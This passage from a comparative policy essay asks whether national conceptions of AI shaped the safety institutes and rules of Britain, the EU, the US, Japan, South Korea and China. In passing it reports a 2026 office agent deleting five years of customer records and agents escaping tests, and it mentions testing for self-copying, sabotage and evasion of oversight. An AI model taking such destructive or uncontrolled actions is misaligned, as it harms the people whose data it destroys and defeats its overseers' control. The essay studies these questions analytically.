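China published its guidelines on agents in May, before any of these disclosures, so they cannot show how officials reacted to the incidents. At most, they suggest that officials in Beijing did not need the disclosures to start writing rules about agents.

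### Predictions and responses

The predictions below follow from how a government holding each conception of AI would treat the office agent that deleted five years of customer records. Predictions are easier to fit to a known outcome, so a match in the table is weaker evidence than a mismatch.

Britain and the EU came closest to responding as predicted, though neither did so fully. British ministers sought powers to inspect developers, which any regulator might want, and the EU's advisers discussed models drifting from their objectives. The clearest common response, in Europe, Britain, Japan and one American agency, was to seek more information from developers. Governments differed more over the legal grounds for demanding it.

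| Government | Closest conception | Predicted response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Agent, at the institute | Find out why the model did it and change the tests | Paused tests, added safeguards, studied the model's behaviour; ministers sought inspection powers |
| European Union | Product | Ask whether the maker had met its duties | Demanded information; reportedly planned formal investigations; faces a dispute over whether tests are exempt |
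| United States | Tool and infrastructure, with AI as a strategic asset | Protect networks, prosecute misuse, leave developers free | Signed a voluntary accord; the consumer regulator demanded documents |
| Japan | Tool | Advise users and rely on existing law | Continued a review begun earlier, now expected to bring penalties for companies |
| South Korea | Tool, product and infrastructure | Clarify companies' duties and keep building | Preferred clarification; critics sought more safety funding |
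| China | Infrastructure | Monitor agents, limit their permissions, prepare for emergencies | Had issued guidelines on agents in May, before the incidents |

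## Did the ideas shape the institutions?

The six governments' responses to the escaped agents of 2026 only partly matched their conceptions of AI, and even a perfect match would have done little to settle whether the ideas shaped the institutions. Officials may regulate AI as a product because they think of it as one, or they may call it a product because they already have a product law. Scholars have argued for decades about whether ideas or laws come first, mostly in relation to other technologies.

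### The argument that ideas matter

The classic study, *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009), compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. It introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary", roughly a nation's shared picture of the future it wants to reach through science and technology. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and had to be contained. The South Korean state pursued "atoms for development" and built that goal into its research and its politics.

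Jasanoff and Kim argue that these pictures led the two countries to respond very differently to the same shocks, such as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In South Korea the accident was seen as a minor mechanical and electrical malfunction, according to the notes to *Containing the Atom*, although national newspapers ran articles on the safety of Korean reactors. South Korea also set a much lower limit on liability for nuclear accidents than the United States did. Its limit was 3 billion won in 1975, about $6.2 million, and the government raised it to 50 billion won in 2001, still far below the American total of $10 billion.

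The theory that countries hold lasting pictures of technology explains South Korea's AI policy better than America's. South Korea's AI law fits the theory, since it promotes the industry and caps fines at 30 million won. The US government once presented itself as the regulator of a runaway technology, but it now relies on voluntary agreements for AI.

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, applied the same idea to AI. They read 14 strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2016 to 2020, and studied their rhetoric more than their policies. All four governments told much the same story, in which AI is inevitable, a country that falls behind will lose its prosperity, and strong leaders are needed because the future is uncertain. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this story is inconsistent, because leaders can do little to steer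 an unstoppable technology.

Governments wanted AI for different purposes. German officials wrote about manufacturing and constitutional values, and French officials about health, clean transport and human progress. In 2018, the Trump administration called AI a "tool to empower the American worker". Chinese planners wanted systems that could sense and forecast threats to social stability. The American and Chinese texts are close to the tool and infrastructure conceptions, though this is again an interpretation.

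Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that such visions can lock a country in, because a government that promises a future puts money behind it and then has to deliver or lose credibility. This is plausible, but they did not trace the spending to see whether it happened. They also write that the visions reflect cultural, political and economic differences between the countries. If so, those differences could explain both the visions and the policies.

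The concept of an imaginary makes a causal test harder. Jasanoff and Kim, as quoted by Bareis and Katzenbach, hold that imaginaries are always associated with active uses of state power, such as allocating funds. If a vision counts as an imaginary only when the state spends money on it, then imaginaries and spending go together by definition, and a study cannot show that imaginaries cause spending.

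*AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI review by Matthijs Maas, avoids this problem by treating ideas as comparisons that people could have made differently. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "critical strategic asset", and describes five stages at which they can matter: when engineers choose what to build, when academics study its effects, when an issue reaches the political agenda, when officials weigh their options, and when legislators and courts apply the law.

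Two of Maas's examples resemble the case of the safety institutes. For over a decade the American armed forces called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. Maas credits this metaphor with expanding the military's role in computer security and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. His Soviet example is closer to the difference between the tool and agent conceptions. After political campaigns against cybernetics in the early 1950s, the dominant view in Soviet science was that computers were "tools to think with". Researchers turned to managing large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the United States was four years into a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think".

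But the Soviet campaigns were anti-American, so the idea was adopted for political reasons before it influenced the research. Maas also reports a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect policy preferences. Most people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended stricter policing. Those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures, but a smaller majority of them still preferred policing.

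Research on AI metaphors has since produced more catalogues. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes one that sorts the ways people make AI sound human into eight categories. Such lists help analysts notice comparisons, but do not show whether they changed a law.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that governments gave AI to agencies they already had, which they could do without any theory of AI. The American institute went to a standards agency, the Japanese one to an agency for information technology and the Korean one to a telecommunications laboratory. IAPS notes that Singapore also converted an existing body. An existing agency has staff, a budget and legal authority, and it will apply its usual methods to AI. British ministers made the same choice for regulation. Ellie Sweet, then head of AI regulation strategy at the science department,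 told a seminar that it was better for expert regulators to apply the principles within their existing remits, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*.

A second rival explanation is that governments followed the interests of their firms. American officials shortened the proposed review of new models after companies objected, and South Korea set its threshold for safety duties at a level that no Korean model had reached. But Japan and the EU both depend heavily on American frontier models, and they chose nearly opposite rules. A defender of this explanation could say that Japan needs AI more because it is short of workers. That may explain part of the difference, though European companies also want to use AI cheaply, and the EU passed its AI Act despite their complaints.

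Governments may also have copied Britain. IAPS found that the process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. 유, 노 and colleagues describe how South Korea made its plans for an institute official at the Seoul summit, which it co-hosted with Britain. Copying is sensible when nobody knows what works, and it gets a country into meetings with other institutes. But a government that copies could end up with an institute based on an idea of AI it does not hold.

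Elections and individuals matter too, and on this view a country's conception of AI is the opinion of whoever is in power. Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit and announced the British institute there, and Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on his first day back in office. Bareis and Katzenbach accept that changes of government strongly affect AI strategies, and cite the 2016 American election.

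The most awkward objection is that institutions shaped governments' ideas of AI, rather than the reverse. NIST is a standards agency whose work is measurement, and it came to treat AI as a set of measurable risks. Park traces part of South Korea's law to a ministry that once regulated telephone companies. In Britain, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about losing control of AI shortly before he called for an international agreement on keeping control of it.

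These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ideas shape institutions | The conception comes first, and when it changes, the work changes |
| Existing agencies | An institute's work resembles its host's earlier work |
| Firms' interests | Rules are lightest where a country's own firms would bear them |
| Copying | Institutes look alike and appear soon after the British one |
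| Elections and individuals | Work changes when leaders change |
| Institutions teach governments | Officials come to describe AI in terms of what their agency already does |

### Which came first

| Government | Early statement of the conception | Institution | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Human-centric principles, 2019 | J-AISI, February 2024; AI law, 2025 | Conception first |
| European Union | Draft AI Act, April 2021 | Product-safety system, long before; AI Office, 2024 | Old institution, then conception, then new office |
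| South Korea | Bill to "allow first, regulate later", by 2023 | Ministry, long before; Korea AISI, November 2024 | Old institution first |
| China | National AI plan, July 2017 | Rules for online services from 2021; CnAISDA, February 2025 | Conception before the AI rules |
| United Kingdom | White paper, March 2023 | Taskforce, April 2023; institute, November 2023 | Almost together |
| United States | AI as a tool for workers, 2018; statute, January 2021 | Institute, November 2023 | Conception first, but it changed with the president |

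Japan best fits the argument that ideas shaped the institutions. According to the timeline in CSIS (2025), its 2019 principles and two sets of government guidelines came well before its institute. But a ministry's 2017 draft had already included controllability, a principle closer to the agent conception. Japan therefore had at least two ideas of AI available, and the one that lasted was the one ministries could carry out by advising businesses. It is harder to show why officials kept that idea than to show that it existed.

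Britain's white paper warned about autonomous systems one month before the taskforce that became UK AISI was created. The same government was working on both, so the dates cannot show which influenced the other. The order is clearer in China, but the 2017 national plan does not match the later rules well. The plan described AI that would keep society stable, while the rules of 2021 to 2023 dealt mainly with content. The role of the agency that already supervised online services explains those rules better than the plan does.

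### Whether new names changed the work

A renaming is the nearest thing to an experiment here, because officials change the words on a known date. Three papers draw conclusions from the British and American cases. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) treats Britain's change from "safety" to "security" as proof that the two words serve different purposes in English, a difference that the Chinese word *anquan* hides. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, and that politicians rather than technical experts made the decision. *Position* (2026) compares the renamings with the summit titles, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It accepts that each change had its own cause, but sees a common move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

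*Position* claims only that the dominant public frame changed, which is correct. The institutes' work followed that frame less closely. Ministers narrowed UK AISI's scope by ruling out a focus on bias, but the institute kept testing for loss of control. The American institute got new tasks in June 2025, such as comparing American models with foreign ones. But a new administration set those tasks, and the later switch to "Super Intelligence" brought no new ones.

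This supports the explanation that elections shaped the institutions, but only in the United States. The British institute began under Sunak and has continued through a change of governing party and another change of prime minister. Japan kept its voluntary approach under more than one prime minister before the incidents and cyber fears of 2026 raised doubts about it.

Someone who thinks ideas shaped the institutions can fairly argue that the British renaming proves little, because ministers changed the name but not their views about AI. But anyone who accepts this argument cannot also cite the renaming as evidence that those views shifted.

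### Same idea, different bodies

The view of AI as an agent has led to very different arrangements. Britain built a laboratory with no legal powers. The EU wrote a code, backed by a regulator, under which developers check their own models for dangerous tendencies. Chinese officials included loss of control in a voluntary framework. Japan's 2017 principle did not lead to a testing body.

Governments that see AI as a tool have also built different institutions. Japan's institute publishes guides for companies, while in the United States the NSA uses classified benchmarks to decide which models defenders should get first. Officials in both countries worry mainly about what people will do with AI, so the difference probably comes more from which agencies are in charge than from any disagreement about what AI is.

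A government's conception of AI might still determine at least what testers look for. It does so in Britain, where testers measure whether models copy themselves or sabotage research, and in the EU's code. In China, however, the tests for filing a chatbot leave out loss of control, which the country's framework describes.

### Same design, different ideas

It is at least as common for governments with different conceptions of AI to build similar institutions. The British, American and Japanese institutes started from much the same design, which is why IAPS grouped them together in 2024. Their governments did not share a conception of AI, so copying explains the resemblance better than ideas do. The IAPS study did not cover why the institutes emerged.

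The institutes were less alike in budget, staffing and structure than in name and mission. Governments can copy a name and a mission statement in a few weeks, but they have to recruit scientists at home. IAPS listed £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers for the British institute, $10 million and about a dozen staff for the American one, and no clear figure for Japan's. OMFIF, a financial think tank, called the Japanese institute "very similar to the UK's" in June 2024, but noted in the same passage that it spread its work across many government departments, unlike the British one.

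The EU did not copy the design. IAPS counts the EU's AI Office as a separate development because the EU had begun planning how to govern AI in 2021, two years before Bletchley. This also supports the copying explanation, because the EU already had its own plan and so had the least need to copy one.

### Japan borrows an institute

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida joined the Bletchley summit online on 2 November 2023 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). On 21 December he told the government's AI Strategy Council that Japan would have a safety institute too. The council met for 25 minutes, and the agenda in the official minutes lists the Hiroshima process, the draft guidelines for business and the council's work for the next year, but not a safety institute.

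Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reports that Kishida cited growing international awareness of AI safety and Japan's need for a body to research evaluation methods and create standards. When the institute opened on 14 February, METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) likewise described it as a response to "the growing international interests". The Japan AI Safety Institute's own slides (2025) trace its origin to the Hiroshima process and the British summit. None of these accounts mentions a new danger or a new view of AI in Japan.

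Japan's case is strong evidence of copying. Japan had its human-centric principles for almost five years without founding an institute, then founded one within months of Britain announcing its own. The Japanese Cabinet Office's planning paper for the new body included a reference page on the British institute.

The same paper shows what officials did with the model. They planned to publish a Japanese translation of the American risk framework by the end of March 2024, and a comparison of it with Japan's guidelines for business by the end of May. By July they would decide what an evaluation should cover, and by August they would draft a procedure for red teaming. J-AISI's staff were to meet the British and American directors in March, but had to consult the ministries in advance about how to deal with foreign bodies. The plan included no tests of frontier models. It also left out accrediting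 AI companies, a job that Digital Watch had reported in December.

Existing agencies explain much of this. According to the EU-Japan Centre (2024), METI planned to contribute through a national research institute and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which became the host. Minutes of the first meeting between ministries, on 29 February, list officials from the police, defence, foreign affairs and education among those present. A body that answers to so many ministries will agree on a guide more easily than it will risk a difficult experiment.

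Ideas also explain part of it. Six weeks after the launch, Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) gave the Strategy Council a list of AI risks: more sophisticated crime, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks, disinformation, copyright infringement, and effects on jobs and schools. None of these involves a system acting on its own, the risk that sets the British institute apart, so Japanese officials had adopted the idea of a safety institute without the concern behind it.

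J-AISI had little money, so it is hard to tell whether it wrote guides because of its government's ideas about AI or because it could afford little else. The plan of early 2024 suggests that guides were the intention from the start, but officials may have planned around a small budget even then.

Japan's case offers little support for the reverse claim, that the institution shaped the ideas. Science Japan's *Toward safe and reliable AI* (2024) reports that in August 2024, six months after J-AISI opened, the government began to examine whether it needed an AI law. The law that followed still promoted AI and left companies free to ignore J-AISI. When official language about agents changed in 2026, the governing party cited Claude Mythos, an American model, rather than any J-AISI finding.

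### The EU extends its product law

In the EU, the institution shaped the ideas, because it existed decades before anyone thought of applying it to AI. European officials drafted the AI Act using their existing power over the internal market and method for regulating goods.

Maas's review makes the best argument that the idea mattered anyway. He writes that describing AI systems as products implies that product-safety law will suit them, though that law may miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that are hard to classify as consumer harms. Both problems came up, as lawyers now dispute whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test, and critics doubt that a safety file can deal with discrimination by a hiring program.

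However, product law has these gaps whatever anyone thinks AI is. The Act would look much the same if its drafters had seen AI as a potential agent but used only the legal power they had, so the gaps fit both explanations.

Bareis and Katzenbach found that Germany's national AI strategy envisioned AI in factories, while France's envisioned it serving humanity. The EU AI Act, as a law on products, fits the German vision fairly well but not the French one, yet it applies to both countries. This is better explained by the EU treaty they share than by a shared view of AI.

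Even so, existing law cannot fully explain the difference. Britain inherited the EU's product rules when it left, but only the EU modelled an AI law on them. The British government chose not to in 2023, partly because ministers were promoting a lighter approach to business than the EU's. Politics could therefore account for the different choices even if Britain and the EU agreed about what AI is.

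When general-purpose models arrived, legislators wrote a separate chapter for them rather than leaving them out or forcing them into the high-risk list. Under the code that followed, developers look for signs that a model resists changes to its goals. A new idea of AI entered the law, but the duties still fall on a supplier and depend on the supplier placing something on the market.

The dispute over the summer's incidents follows from that. The Commission official who compared an escaped model to a virus from a laboratory was using an analogy to extend an existing law to a new case. Maas expects this of lawyers, who find it easier to extend a rule than to renegotiate it. In the EU, the old institution determined who has duties and when they begin, and a newer idea influenced what developers have to look for.

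### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Interviews would help most with Japan. The officials who wrote J-AISI's first plan could say whether anyone proposed testing frontier models and, if so, whether colleagues rejected the idea because of its cost, a ministry's objection, or a belief that it was irrelevant. Researchers would have to allow for hindsight, since the officials now know that the government wants a larger institute.

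Drafts are more reliable evidence than later accounts because nobody can revise them afterwards. South Korea's legislators removed "allow first, regulate later" from their bill after civic groups protested, which is evidence of political pressure. China's standards committee left AI deception and biological weapons out of its national standard for chatbots, although an earlier document had mentioned them. Minutes or comments on the omission, if they exist, might show whether the committee thought the risks were unreal or just did not belong in a test of chatbots.

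Researchers could also code texts from before and after a change, using the same rules and coders who do not know the dates. For the British renaming, they could compare what UK AISI tested in the year before February 2025 with what it tested in the year after, and compare ministers' speeches from the same two years. If the speeches changed and the tests did not, the renaming was mostly a change in presentation.

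Recent studies do not answer this question. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) counted ten keywords in official AI documents from around the world. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the EU AI Act, 0.742% in the British text, 0.230% in the Japanese and 0.046% in the Chinese. "Safe" made up 0.513% in the British text and 0.035% in the Japanese. The paper also found that none of the national documents dealt with AGI.

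The British and Japanese figures fit the idea that the two governments saw AI differently. But the counts come from a single moment, so they cannot show whether the words came before the institutions. Some are also very small. The Chinese percentages match a text of about 2,160 words in which "risk" appears once, "safe" three times and "secure" never. The absence of "secure" may only reflect a translator's choice, since *anquan* covers both "safe" and "secure". Guo and Zhang's study of the words near "safety" does not show change over time either, because it pooled texts from 2023 to 2025, across a change of American president.

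*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* comes closer to answering this question because it follows one institute over time and counts two changes of mandate in 15 months. It compares the mandates but not the tests the institute ran under them.

J-AISI's budget may soon provide better evidence than any of these studies. Its funding and staff are growing quickly, so a lack of money will no longer explain what it does. If it starts looking for models that evade oversight, as the British institute does, lack of money was probably the main obstacle. If it mostly adds more tests of misuse, the case that ideas shaped its work becomes stronger. Its plans so far are mostly about misuse, with some work on agents and robots.
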